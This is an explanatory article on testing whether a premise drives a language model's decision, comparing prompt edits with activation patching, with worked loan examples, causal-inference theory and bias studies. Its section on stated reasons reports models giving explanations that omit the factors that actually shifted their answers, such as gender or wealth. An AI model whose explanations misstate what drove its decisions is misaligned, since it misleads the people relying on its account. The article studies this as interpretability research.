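# Changing a Premise in the Prompt or Inside the Model: Text Edits and Activation Patching Compared

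## What it means to change one premise and nothing else

A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. To get a decision from it, someone can describe a case, ask a question about it and take the most likely answer. An investigator may then want to know whether the model gave that answer because of one particular premise, a piece of information in the description that may count for or against the decision.

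To find out whether a premise affects a model's decision, an investigator can run a counterfactual test: change the premise, run the model again and see whether the decision changes. The investigator could also ask the model for its reasons, but the reply may not match the computation behind the decision. The premise can be changed in the prompt, with a text edit, or inside the model, by overwriting some of the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Either way, the test shows the premise's effect only to the extent that the change leaves alone everything else that bears on the decision.

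Take a model that receives this prompt:

> The applicant repaid her last loan late. She earns 40,000 a year. Approve a new loan? Yes or No

Suppose the model answers No. We then replace "late" with "early" and leave every other word the same. If the model now answers Yes, something about that replacement made the difference, and the late repayment is the obvious candidate.

Observing the model's decisions alone would not show which premise it responds to. Across a thousand real applications, it might refuse late payers far more often than early ones but respond only to income, if late payers also tend to earn less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* distinguishes observing that a variable has some value from setting it to that value. Barometer readings and storms are correlated because both depend on air pressure, but moving the needle by hand does not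 cause a storm.

"Changing the premise" can mean changing the words, the information they convey, or the internal state that the model forms on reading them. Changing one usually changes the others, but not always. Replacing "late" with "after the due date" changes the words but hardly changes the information. Adding a sentence saying that a fault at the bank held up the payment leaves "late" in place but removes most of what it implies about the applicant. An investigator can also leave the prompt alone, record the numbers that the model computes for "early" in the other prompt, and write them over the ones it computes for "late". *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) edits both text and internal state. It compares prompts with and without a suggestion, then replaces internal states from one condition with the corresponding states from the other.

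### Where the premise goes inside a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a numbered position. If every word in the loan prompt is one token, "late" is at position 7.

At each position the model keeps a running list of numbers, a vector, which researchers call the residual stream. It starts out as a vector that the model looks up for the token at that position. The model then passes it through a stack of layers, often dozens of them. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron, a small network), which works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to the running vector:

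state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the vector at one layer and one position. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In the loan case, only the scores for "Yes" and "No" matter.

Because attention draws only on the current and earlier positions, replacing "late" with "early" leaves every activation at positions 1 to 6 unchanged. It can alter every activation from position 7 onward, including those at "40,000" and at the question. Changing one word in the prompt can therefore change thousands of numbers in the model, and the premise has no single location there. Each activation also holds more than one piece of information. Since the layers keep adding to the same vector, the activation at "late" may carry the identity of the word, the fact that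 it describes a repayment, and whatever else attention has brought over from "applicant" and "loan". Overwriting the whole vector overwrites all of this together.

### Log odds and total effect

A Yes or No answer is a coarse measure, because an edit can make Yes much more likely without changing the answer. Researchers therefore often use the log odds, also called the logit difference, which is the score for "Yes" minus the score for "No". A positive value means the model favours Yes. It is called the log odds because, once the model turns scores into probabilities, the probability of Yes divided by that of No equals *e* raised to this difference. The scores of all other tokens cancel out of that ratio.

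The numbers below are invented, for the loan prompt and for a variant with a higher income.

| Repayment | Income | Score for Yes | Score for No | Log odds | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| late | 40,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | No |
| early | 40,000 | 3.5 | 2.0 | +1.5 | Yes |
| late | 120,000 | 4.0 | 1.8 | +2.2 | Yes |
| early | 120,000 | 4.6 | 1.5 | +3.1 | Yes |

Yes gets about 27% of the probability on the two answers when the log odds are −1.0, and about 82% when they are +1.5. The base input is the prompt being tested, here the one with "late", and the source input is the prompt that supplies the alternative. The total effect is the change in log odds when the source input replaces the whole base input. At an income of 40,000, it is 1.5 − (−1.0) = 2.5.

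At 120,000, the same word change moves the log odds by only 0.9, and the answer is Yes both times. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the causal effect of changing one variable as a difference between two outcomes in stated background circumstances, because in any system that does more than add up its inputs, the size of the difference depends on the other causes. The smaller effect is therefore not a defect in the measure, and we can say how much late repayment matters to this model only after specifying the rest of the application.

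A premise can also affect an outcome even when its total effect is zero. Suppose that a variable X affects an outcome Y directly with strength *a*, and also affects an intermediate Z with strength *b*, which in turn affects Y with strength *c*. Then Y changes by *a* + *bc* for each unit of X, and if *a* = −*bc* it does not change at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls X a direct cause of Y in this case, but not a total cause. A model might lower the log odds by 1.5 because late payers are risky and raise them by 1.5 because late payers bring in extra interest. Changing the word would then leave the log odds unchanged, although the premise affects them along both routes. To detect these effects, an investigator has to change the premise while holding the intermediate variable fixed with a separate intervention, which is hard to do with words alone.

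A backup cause can also keep the answer the same when a premise changes. The encyclopedia gives the example of a gene that shapes a trait and a spare gene that takes over when the main one fails, so knocking out the main gene doesn't change the trait. Similarly, if the loan prompt also mentioned an unpaid credit card debt, the model might answer No with either "late" or "early". A geneticist would disable the spare gene first and then vary the main one. The equivalent here is to remove the debt from the prompt and repeat the test.

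### Woodward's conditions

What has to be true of a change before its result counts as evidence about the premise? The philosopher James Woodward gave the standard answer in *Making Things Happen* (2003), a book that explains causes as things one could manipulate in order to change their effects. He calls a suitable manipulation an intervention, and defines it relative to a supposed cause and a supposed effect. With the premise as cause and the decision as effect, the conditions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them, come to this:

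1. The edit alone determines the premise, and cuts it off from whatever determined it before.
2. The edit does not affect the decision by any route that bypasses the premise.
3. Nothing that brings the edit about also affects the decision by a route that bypasses the premise.
4. The edit leaves every other cause of the decision at its old value, except for causes that lie on the path from the premise to the decision.

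*Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, by Baumgartner and Gebharter, quotes the 2003 book, whose wording differs slightly on the last point. The book requires the intervention to be statistically independent of any cause that reaches the effect without passing through the variable under test.

The ban on bypass routes rules out placebo effects, in which a patient may recover because a doctor handed over a pill, even though the drug in it does nothing. The word "early" could have a similar effect in the loan prompt. If "early" has more positive associations than "late" in most of the model's training text, it might shift the answer toward Yes whatever it describes, and that part of the shift would have nothing to do with the repayment.

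How an edit is made matters when an investigator pairs existing prompts instead of writing them by hand, because the prompts may differ in more than the intended premise. For example, early payers in a bank's files may also earn more, so a source input from those files would bring in a higher income along with the early repayment. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026), a causal study of how language models choose among numbers, distinguishes a change imposed within one prompt from a natural contrast carried over from another.

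An edit that changes one premise may also change causes on the path from that premise to the decision. If the edited prompt says that the applicant repaid early, for example, a model may infer that she has money to spare and favour approval for that reason. The edit has then changed more than the date of repayment, but the resulting shift is part of the premise's effect because it came about through the premise. If the edit also changed "40,000" to "60,000", any shift caused by the new figure would not be part of that effect.

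### Isolation and the fat hand

These conditions yield a standard for comparing edits called isolation, the degree to which an edit changes the intended premise without changing anything else that bears on the decision, except as a result of the premise change. Woodward's conditions are all-or-nothing, but isolation comes in degrees, which suits the practical case better. Suppose the word "early" adds 0.4 to the log odds wherever it appears in a prompt of this kind. If the contributions add up, 2.1 of the total effect of 2.5 is due to the premise and 0.4 to the word. The edit isolates the premise imperfectly, but well enough to support the conclusion that the repayment mattered.

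An edit that changes more than the intended premise is "fat-handed". Baumgartner and Gebharter, following Richard Scheines, define a fat-handed intervention as one that influences its ultimate effect along two or more causal paths. Eberhardt and Scheines, in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, use the term for interventions that act on two variables in a correlated way. The harmful case here is a path that bypasses the premise. Replacing "late" with "early, out of her savings" is fat-handed in this sense because it also adds that the applicant has savings, which may count toward approval on their own. The log odds would probably move further than under the clean edit, and since the output would not reveal why, a careless reader would mistake the larger movement for stronger evidence.

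Making the same change in several ways can help reveal a fat-handed edit, one that changes more than the intended premise. On the interventionist reading, "if the repayment had been early, the answer would have been Yes" has to hold for every intervention that makes the repayment early in the given background. If "early" yields Yes and "ahead of schedule" yields No, either one of the edits changes something besides the premise or the premise needs a sharper definition.

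An edit inside the model can change many numbers and still change only one premise. If the model's record of the late repayment consists of a pattern across many activations, changing the record means changing that pattern, so the number of activations changed does not by itself make the edit fat-handed. In Baumgartner and Gebharter's example, nobody can make a mimosa's leaves fold without changing something in the cells whose collapse is the folding. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand that an intervention on a higher-level variable leave its lower-level basis unchanged, because under that demand no higher-level variable could ever be a cause.

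The harder problem is choosing which pattern to put in its place. Total cholesterol is the sum of a protective kind, HDL, and a harmful kind, LDL, so an instruction to set someone's total to a given level is ambiguous. *well defined interventions and causal variable choice* points out that the same total can go with different risks of heart disease. Similarly, more than one pattern of activations might count as "repaid early" by some test and still have different effects on the answer. A natural choice is the pattern the model forms when it reads "early", which is the one interchange interventions use. The textbook-style treatment in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) holds that such swaps allow "definitive causal claims". That is fair for claims about the activations the investigator swapped, but the swap does not show whether those activations carry the whole premise and nothing else.

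Text edits and internal edits also differ in how much of the model's ordinary working they preserve. Eberhardt and Scheines distinguish hard interventions, which cut a variable off from all its usual causes, from soft ones, which shift the variable while those causes continue to act. Assigning people an income at random would be a hard intervention, and adding 10,000 dollars a year to whatever they already earn would be a soft one. A text edit acts like a soft intervention on the model's internal state, because the model still computes that state from the entire prompt. Overwriting the state is a hard intervention. It meets the requirement that the edit alone determine the premise, but Eberhardt and Scheines, citing John Campbell, describe a problem with such interventions on human minds. A belief induced in a person normally depends on what the person believed before, and if it does not,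 one may doubt whether the person who holds it is still the same subject.

Similarly, an overwritten state in a model might not fit the rest of the computation. Suppose the loan prompt also mentions a late fee. The state a model forms when it reads "early" in that prompt can reflect the fee, but a state copied from a prompt without the fee does not. Philosophers disagree about whether causal claims may rest on changes of this sort. Some hold that an investigator may set a variable to any value and ask what follows, without saying how it could have come to have that value. Others hold that the intervention must be possible in some substantial sense, even if nobody could carry it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of the moon and the tides. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's pull without disturbing the tides in some other way, but Newtonian theory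 still determines what changing the pull alone would do. No comparable theory exists for the inside of a language model. A text edit at least produces an input that the model could receive in ordinary use, whereas an internal edit can put the model into a state that no prompt would produce.

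## Changing the premise in the text

An investigator can change a premise in a prompt by deleting it, negating it, substituting another word or rewriting the passage around it. Each edit gives the model a new text, which nearly always differs from the original in more than the premise.

### Deletion, negation, substitution and rewriting

Deleting the word "late" from the loan prompt leaves "The applicant repaid her last loan." Most people would assume she paid on time, since a description of a loan applicant would normally mention a late payment. The deletion may therefore nearly reverse the premise. Deleting the whole sentence avoids this but removes too much, because the prompt no longer shows that she has ever repaid a loan, which may count in her favour. It also leaves "She" in the next sentence without anyone to refer to.

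Some researchers mark where text was removed instead. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses prompts that warn that words in the paragraph may be replaced with REDACTED, and it accepts "unknown" as an answer. In the loan prompt, this marker would make the model less likely to read the missing text as "on time". But few loan files contain redacted words, and the model may respond to the redaction itself.

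Negating the premise gives "The applicant did not repay her last loan late." That is true if she paid on time, paid early, or never paid, which would be worse than paying late. The prompt also still contains the word "late", so a model that reacts to that word wherever it appears in a loan file will still react to it.

Substituting "early" for "late" keeps the sentence grammatical and, if each word is one token, leaves every later word in the same position. But the result depends on which replacement the investigator chooses, since a model may treat "early" and "on time" differently. The test measures the effect of "late" relative to "early", and "late" has an effect only relative to some alternative.

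A person or a language model can also rewrite the passage, changing several sentences at once so that they still fit together. A careless writer might produce "The applicant repaid her last loan early, after a promotion at work", which reads naturally but adds a promotion. The usual safeguard is to give the writer instructions. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) instructs a language model to change one target concept, keep the text logical and coherent, aim for minimal changes and explain each change. For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite restaurant reviews, while for *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite test questions.

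Small edits are not always clean ones. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) scores edits that language models write by their flip rate, which is how often the edit changes the predicted answer, and by how close the new text stays to the old:

closeness = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into another. Changing "40,000" to "90,000" replaces one character but more than doubles the applicant's income, while changing "late" to "after the due date" takes many more edits and barely changes the meaning. The flip rate misses any shift in the log odds that doesn't change the answer. The study also measures the share of edits that fall inside passages human annotators marked as evidence for the answer. This is closer to a measure of isolation, but the promotion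 would still pass this test because it is in the same sentence as the repayment.

### How an edit reaches beyond the premise

A model may infer more from a premise than the text states. From a late repayment, for example, it may infer that the applicant was short of money. Survey researchers have the same problem with people. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that respondents who learn one attribute of a case update their beliefs about others. For example, calling a country "a democracy" changes where they think it is. An experiment has information equivalence when respondents' beliefs about the background are the same whichever version they read.

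The model's inference of hardship is part of the premise's total effect, so it does not invalidate a test of that effect. But if the question is whether the model penalises lateness in someone whose finances are otherwise the same, the edit has changed a second factor, hardship. The investigator can try to hold this constant by adding "Her savings have not changed in five years" to both versions of the prompt. The model might still draw other inferences, perhaps about how organised she is.

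An edit can also contradict the rest of the prompt. Suppose the loan file also mentions that the bank charged the applicant a penalty fee. If the investigator changes "late" to "early" but leaves the fee in, the model may treat "early" as a mistake or the fee as a sign of some other trouble, and the measured effect of the premise would probably be too small. Deleting the fee makes the file consistent again, but a fee might count against the applicant on its own, so the investigator has to decide whether it is a consequence of the premise or a second premise.

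Language models that write edits make errors of this kind. In one medical question that Matton and colleagues reproduce, GPT-4o deleted an ultrasound finding of a mass near the patient's womb. The edited question made little sense because it still asked what type of cell "this adnexal mass" came from. In another, GPT-4o removed the word "man" to hide the patient's sex but left the pronoun "he", so the text still showed that the patient was male.

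Length and wording can affect the answer even if they carry no information about the case. "Two months ahead of schedule" is longer and more formal than "late". A control edit helps separate these effects from the effect of the premise. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of hiring, lending and medical triage decisions, tested whether asking a model to reason step by step changes its decisions. Because that request also lengthens the prompt, the study included a version with an instruction of the same length that did not ask for reasoning. The equivalent for the loan prompt is a paraphrase. If replacing "late" with "after the due date" moves the log odds by 0.5, a shift of 0.5 from another rewording is very weak evidence about the effect of repayment.

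Finally, an edit may make the premise conspicuous. Few people would write that an applicant did *not* repay late unless somebody had suspected it. Merely mentioning a premise can have an effect, whatever its value. Matton and colleagues tested a question about a rich man and a low-income man volunteering at a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with the measurements, the rich man double-checks the oven, and the model must say which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that this was undetermined. When all mention of wealth was removed, both GPT models frequently chose the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues suggest that training against harmful answers makes the models decline to choose when a question mentions social identity. Swapping the two men's wealth keeps the mention, so a swap alone would not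 have revealed this effect.

### Names as signals of race

Investigators who want to know whether a decision depends on race usually change the person's name rather than state their race, since job and loan applications contain names anyway. This design follows a field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in which they sent fictitious résumés with randomly assigned names to employers advertising in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Changing the name seems an almost ideal edit because a name is short, fits into any résumé and contradicts nothing.

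But names also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers were inferring class from them. *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues, 2022) reports five surveys in which 11,530 people in the United States gave 151,899 judgements of 1,000 combinations of first and last names. Respondents judged people with Black and Hispanic names to have less education, lower incomes and a lower social class than people with White names. Changing Emily to Lakisha therefore changes at least two signals, race and class, that could affect a loan decision.

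Stating a person's education may not be enough to hold perceived class fixed. In one of the five surveys, 1,858 respondents read that a named person had a high school degree, a bachelor's degree from a state school or one from a private Ivy League school. They still placed people with Black names in a lower class than people with White names. The Ivy League degree narrowed the gap considerably but did not close it. An investigator could instead pick Black names with higher-class associations, but this may weaken the signal of race. In *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, Gaddis (2017) found that respondents were less likely to perceive a name as Black if highly educated Black mothers commonly gave it, as with Jalen and Nia, than if less educated Black mothers did, as with DaShawn and Tanisha.

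Names suggest more than race and class. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) reports that people perceive Hispanic names as markedly more foreign than White names, and as modestly more working-class and less Republican.

As Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge, the surveys are limited because they asked people to think about the class of a name, which nobody asks of a hiring manager reading a résumé. The same gap exists with language models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model's link between a surname and an elite university does not by itself show that the model will favour the surname in a later decision. Evidence that names signal class shows that the test may be measuring class, but not how much of the measured effect is due to class.

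Researchers also disagree about whether to remove the class signal at all. Some consider it part of how racial discrimination works, because people associate Black and Hispanic names with poverty and act on that association, so controlling for class would remove some of the effect under study. Others consider names a poor proxy and think researchers should find names from different groups that suggest the same class. Crabtree and colleagues endorse neither view, but they point out that matching names by class assumes that perceptions of race do not cause perceptions of class. As with late repayment and hardship, investigators have to specify which effect they want to measure before anyone can judge whether the edit isolates it.

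AgentFairBench changed only the names in otherwise identical profiles, with each name signalling one of three racial groups and one of two genders. When Morla and colleagues tested how the names were perceived, the intended race was almost perfectly recognisable, and judgements of socioeconomic status varied with it. They therefore describe any disparity as a response to everything the name conveys. Across four models and 7,909 decisions, the only robust group effects were small ones in hiring, where White male names scored lowest.

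They also correct an error that is easy to make with any text edit. A model that samples its answers can give different scores to the same prompt, so an investigator has to compare the effect of an edit with ordinary variation between runs. An earlier draft of the study divided the spread among six name groups by the difference between two runs of one prompt, got about 2.4, and took this for a substantial disparity. But names with no effect would have produced nearly the same ratio, because the highest and lowest of six random scores are, on average, about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores.

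Different cues for the same group also give different results. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four types of cue for race and found that models' average responses to the same group varied with the cue. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reviewed evidence from 14.8 million prompts and reports that the choice of cue can alter both the size and the direction of the measured bias. A test with one set of names therefore supports a conclusion about those names but is only weak evidence about race.

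### Individual and average effects in restaurant reviews

So far, "the effect of a premise" has meant a shift in one prompt. Abraham and colleagues distinguish this from the effect across many prompts, and their definitions have become a common reference for text edits. Their term "concept" means roughly what "premise" means here. Their concepts are features of a restaurant visit, such as the quality of the food, and the text is a review of the visit.

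Let *u* stand for everything about the visit and the reviewer, and let *x* be the review written when the concept C had the value *c*. The individual causal concept effect of changing *c* to *c′* is

E[model output | do(C = *c′*, U = *u*)] − model output on *x*

The "do" means that an intervention sets the concept to *c′* and leaves the rest of the situation unchanged. The E is an average over the reviews that might then have been written, since one visit could lead to many texts. In practice the researchers have a single edited review, so they estimate the effect as the output on the edited review minus the output on the original. The average causal concept effect is the mean of these differences over a set of reviews.

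For the loan model, changing "late" to "early" has an individual effect on the log odds of 2.5 for an applicant with an income of 40,000 and 0.9 for one with an income of 120,000. If these were the only two applications, the average effect would be 1.7, which is not the effect for either applicant. Someone who wants to know why the model refused a particular woman needs her individual effect.

To obtain such pairs, Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and had crowdworkers edit them. The goal of each edit was to make one concept (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive or negative, or to remove any sign of the reviewer's opinion of it, while leaving everything else unchanged. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers labelled each concept in a text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the whole text from one to five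 stars. In 99 percent of the edits, the majority label for the edited concept matched the goal.

That figure shows that the workers changed what they set out to change. It is weaker evidence that they left everything else unchanged, even though the two texts in each edit pair, the unit used for the estimates, had to have the same labels for the other three concepts. In one pair, the edit meant to make the ambiance negative reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the edit meant to hide the ambiance reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The pair counts as a change in ambiance alone, but the reviewer's whole verdict also changes, and the rating goes from one star to five.

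The researchers mainly tested BERT, an early transformer that is very small by current standards, which they trained to predict the star rating. The table gives the average change in stars, for human raters and for BERT, when an edit removed a negative concept or made it positive.

| Concept | Negative to positive, people | Negative to positive, BERT | Negative to unknown, people | Negative to unknown, BERT |
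|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the model's effects well aligned with the human ones. The four concepts rank in the same order, though service and ambiance had noticeably larger effects on BERT than on people. Among human raters, removing a complaint about the service raised the rating by 0.91 stars on average, nearly as much as the 0.98 from turning it into praise. The averages come from different sets of reviews, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the suspicion that deleting negative information can have much the same effect as replacing it with positive information.

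In 176 pairs, two edits started from the same review and had the same goal, so comparing them shows how much depends on who writes the edit. Most pairs differed by at most one star in their majority rating. Abraham and colleagues conclude that this variation has no major impact on the final score, which is reasonable for averages over hundreds of pairs. It is less reassuring for an individual effect, because one star is more than the average effect of restaurant noise.

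The study tested whether methods for explaining models could predict these effects. Most did no better than a simple baseline that found another real review with the desired labels and compared the model's outputs on the two. Later researchers have also used the reviews to check edits made inside a model.

### Comparing measured effects with stated reasons

Matton and colleagues used text edits to test whether the reasons models give for their answers match the premises that affect those answers. In their opening example, they asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified as a nurse. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74 percent of the time, and its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender. When they swapped the genders and left the rest of the text unchanged, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70 percent of the time, and again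 no explanation mentioned gender.

The full method automates this with GPT-4o, which lists the concepts in a question, proposes alternative values and writes new questions that each change or remove one concept. The model under test answers each version 50 times and explains its answers. The method then measures the concept's effect as how far the distribution of answers after the edit departs from the distribution before it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over the alternatives.

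In the loan example, with Yes and No as the only answers, the divergence for changing "late" to "early" is about 0.66 at an income of 40,000 and about 0.02 at 120,000. The log odds change by 2.5 and 0.9 at the same incomes, so the divergence shrinks much faster than the change in log odds once the model is nearly certain. The divergence is also never negative, so it measures how much the answers change but not in which direction.

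GPT-4o also judges which concepts each explanation presents as influential. A concept's stated effect is the share of explanations that present it this way. Matton and colleagues then correlate measured and stated effects across the concepts in a question. A score of 1 means that explanations cite concepts more often the more they influence the answers, and a negative score means that explanations tend to cite less influential concepts more often. Because 50 answers give only a rough estimate of a distribution, a statistical model pools information from similar concepts in other questions.

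They applied the method to 30 questions designed to elicit social bias and 30 from a medical licensing exam. The intervals are 90 percent credible intervals, meaning that the statistical model gives a 90 percent probability that the score lies within them.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
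| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model scores highest on both sets, but the intervals overlap too much for the ranking to be reliable. Individual questions are more informative. On the bake sale question, the men's wealth had a measured effect of 0.64 on GPT-4o's answers, but its explanations never cited wealth. They all cited the tasks the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03. In a medical question about a student who collapsed at cheerleading practice, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers, 0.32, but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They all cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

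These results depend on how well GPT-4o isolated each concept. The definition assumes that one can change a concept without affecting the others, and Matton and colleagues give examples where that fails. For a question about two friends' sexual orientation, GPT-4o listed as separate concepts how the friends viewed their orientation, how open they were and how dedicated they were to their identity. One sentence conveyed all three, so an edit to one is bound to alter the others. If an explanation then cites only one, its score may reflect a flaw in the list of concepts rather than in the explanation. This problem could well account for small differences in the scores, but large gaps, such as 0.64 against zero citations, are hard to attribute to it alone.

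*LIBERTy* (2026) handles connected concepts by starting from an explicit causal model that specifies which concepts influence which others. A language model writes texts from the concept values the causal model produces, together with background material such as a template and a persona. To change a concept, *LIBERTy* gives it a new value, updates the concepts that depend on it and generates a new text, which is then given to the model under test. Individual and average effects are defined as before.

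If such a model of loan applications made the penalty fee depend on late repayment, changing the repayment from late to early would also remove the fee. The applicant's income, which does not depend on repayment, would stay the same. The contradiction disappears because the rule for what else to change is set before anyone writes the edit. However, the investigators write that rule, and if they leave out a consequence of late repayment, the edited text leaves it out too. Texts built to a specification may also be tidier than a real loan file.

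### The case for editing the text

Despite these side effects, text edits have advantages over edits inside a model. A well-made text edit gives the model an ordinary input, so the model responds as it would in use. Abraham and colleagues warn that altering inputs or internal representations without careful control can produce implausible inputs or network states. Text edits can have this problem too, as the question about the missing mass shows, but a person can read an edited prompt and notice that it makes no sense, which nobody can do with a vector of several thousand numbers.

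Text edits also need no access to the model's internals. Matton and colleagues assume only that they can send a question and sample answers, so they could test models from OpenAI and Anthropic whose weights are not public. The results are less precise, however, because an investigator who cannot see the scores behind an answer has to estimate probabilities by asking repeatedly. With 50 answers, an estimate near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

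Finally, a text edit captures the premise's effect through every route, including any reasoning the model writes out before it answers. The investigator does not need to know where in the model the premise is or how many copies of it there are. Because the edit changes all the routes together, it measures only the total effect and cannot show how much passed through any one layer or position.

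## Swapping the model's whole internal state

Activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, replaces a model's activations at chosen layers and positions with those it computes for another prompt. Researchers use it to find out how much of a premise's effect passes through those layers and positions. A whole-state patch replaces the entire activation at each location, while a subspace patch replaces only part of it.

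### An interchange intervention, step by step

The investigator needs two prompts and a site, which is the set of layers and positions to overwrite. In the loan example, the prompt with "late" is the base input and the one with "early" is the source input. Suppose the model has 24 layers and the site is layer 10 at position 7, where the two prompts differ.

1. Run the model on the source input and store the activation at layer 10, position 7.
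2. Run the model on the base input as far as layer 10.
3. Write the stored activation over the one at position 7 and leave the other positions alone.
4. Let the model compute layers 11 to 24 from this edited state, and read off the scores for "Yes" and "No".

The other positions keep their base activations up to layer 10. From layer 11 onward, attention can carry information from the new activation to the positions after 7.

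Suppose the log odds rise from −1.0 to +0.3. The patch then has an effect of 1.3, which is 52 percent of the total effect of 2.5. Researchers often report this fraction:

recovery = (patched − base) / (source − base)

Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, use this formula with the score of one answer token instead of the log odds, and call the result faithfulness. They call the source input the "clean" prompt and the base input the "corrupted" one, as is common in this field. A recovery of 0 means that the patch had no effect, and 1 means that it moved the output as far as the source prompt does. The value can also fall below 0 or exceed 1.

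### The first interchange interventions

The method has two origins in 2020. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, defined the interchange intervention to find out whether a network follows a particular algorithm. Their task was natural-language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. (In that field the first sentence is called the premise and the second the hypothesis, which is a different use of "premise" from the one here.)

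They wrote 2,678 pairs of sentences that differ in one noun. "The three children are not holding plants" implies "The three children are not holding flowers". Without the "not", the implication runs the other way. BERT, trained only on ordinary inference data, got 94.4 percent of the pairs without "not" right and 2.2 percent of the pairs with it. After further training on sentences with "not", it got 90.0 percent of the pairs with "not" right, even for nouns it had not seen negated in training.

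Geiger and colleagues suspected that BERT now determined which noun was more general, then reversed the result if the sentence contained "not". If so, some activation should hold the result of the first step. Swapping that activation between two examples should reverse the answer if the examples differ in which noun is more general, and leave it unchanged if they don't.

Geiger and colleagues considered 36 places where BERT might hold this result: 12 layers at each of three tokens (the two nouns and a special token at the start). Simple classifiers trained on the activations could recover the result at 34 of the 36, which showed where the information was present but not where BERT used it. After trial swaps, they chose the third layer at the hypothesis's noun and swapped its activation between every pair of examples, about 7 million times. They then searched for groups of examples within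 which every swap had the predicted outcome, and found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37.

If the swaps had changed the answers at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸. Doing better than chance is weak evidence, though. The largest group contained under 4 percent of the examples and only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns, so the activation might carry information that tracks the relation between nouns only among words of similar meaning. Geiger and colleagues claim only that BERT "at least partially" implements the algorithm. They add that their search could have missed larger groups and that whole activations may be too coarse a unit. The second point matters for isolation, because swapping the activation at a noun also swaps everything else the model has stored there.

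### Direct and indirect effects

The other origin is causal mediation analysis, a method for separating the routes by which a cause produces its effect. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, explain it with a drug that gives some patients a headache. Those patients take aspirin, which also affects the disease, so the drug acts on the disease both directly and through the aspirin, which is called the mediator. In a language model, the mediator can be any internal state between the prompt and the answer.

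Measured in log odds, the two effects are:

indirect effect = (base input, mediator set to its source value) − (base input)

direct effect = (source input, mediator held at its base value) − (base input)

An interchange intervention measures the indirect effect, which is 1.3 for the loan prompt and the site at layer 10, position 7. To get the direct effect, the investigator runs the "early" prompt and replaces the activation at the same site with the one from the "late" prompt. If the log odds are then −0.1, the direct effect is −0.1 − (−1.0) = 0.9. The direct effect covers every route that bypasses the chosen site, however long.

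The two effects here add up to 2.2, while the total effect is 2.5. In a linear system they would always sum to the total effect, but a transformer isn't linear, so the effect of one state can depend on another. When states are redundant, the gap can be as large as the total effect. Suppose the model stores the late repayment in two places, and either copy is enough to keep the log odds at −1.0. Changing only the first copy to "early" does nothing because the second is still "late", so the indirect effect through the first copy is 0. Running the "early" prompt with the first copy held at "late" also leaves the log odds at −1.0, so the direct effect is 0. Changing both copies moves the log odds by 2.5. An investigator who measured only the indirect effect would wrongly conclude that the first copy has no influence.

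Vig and colleagues studied gender bias in GPT-2, a family of early language models. After "The nurse said that", one model gave "he" a 3.1 percent probability of coming next and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. They measured the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. In log odds, the shift is about 4.6.

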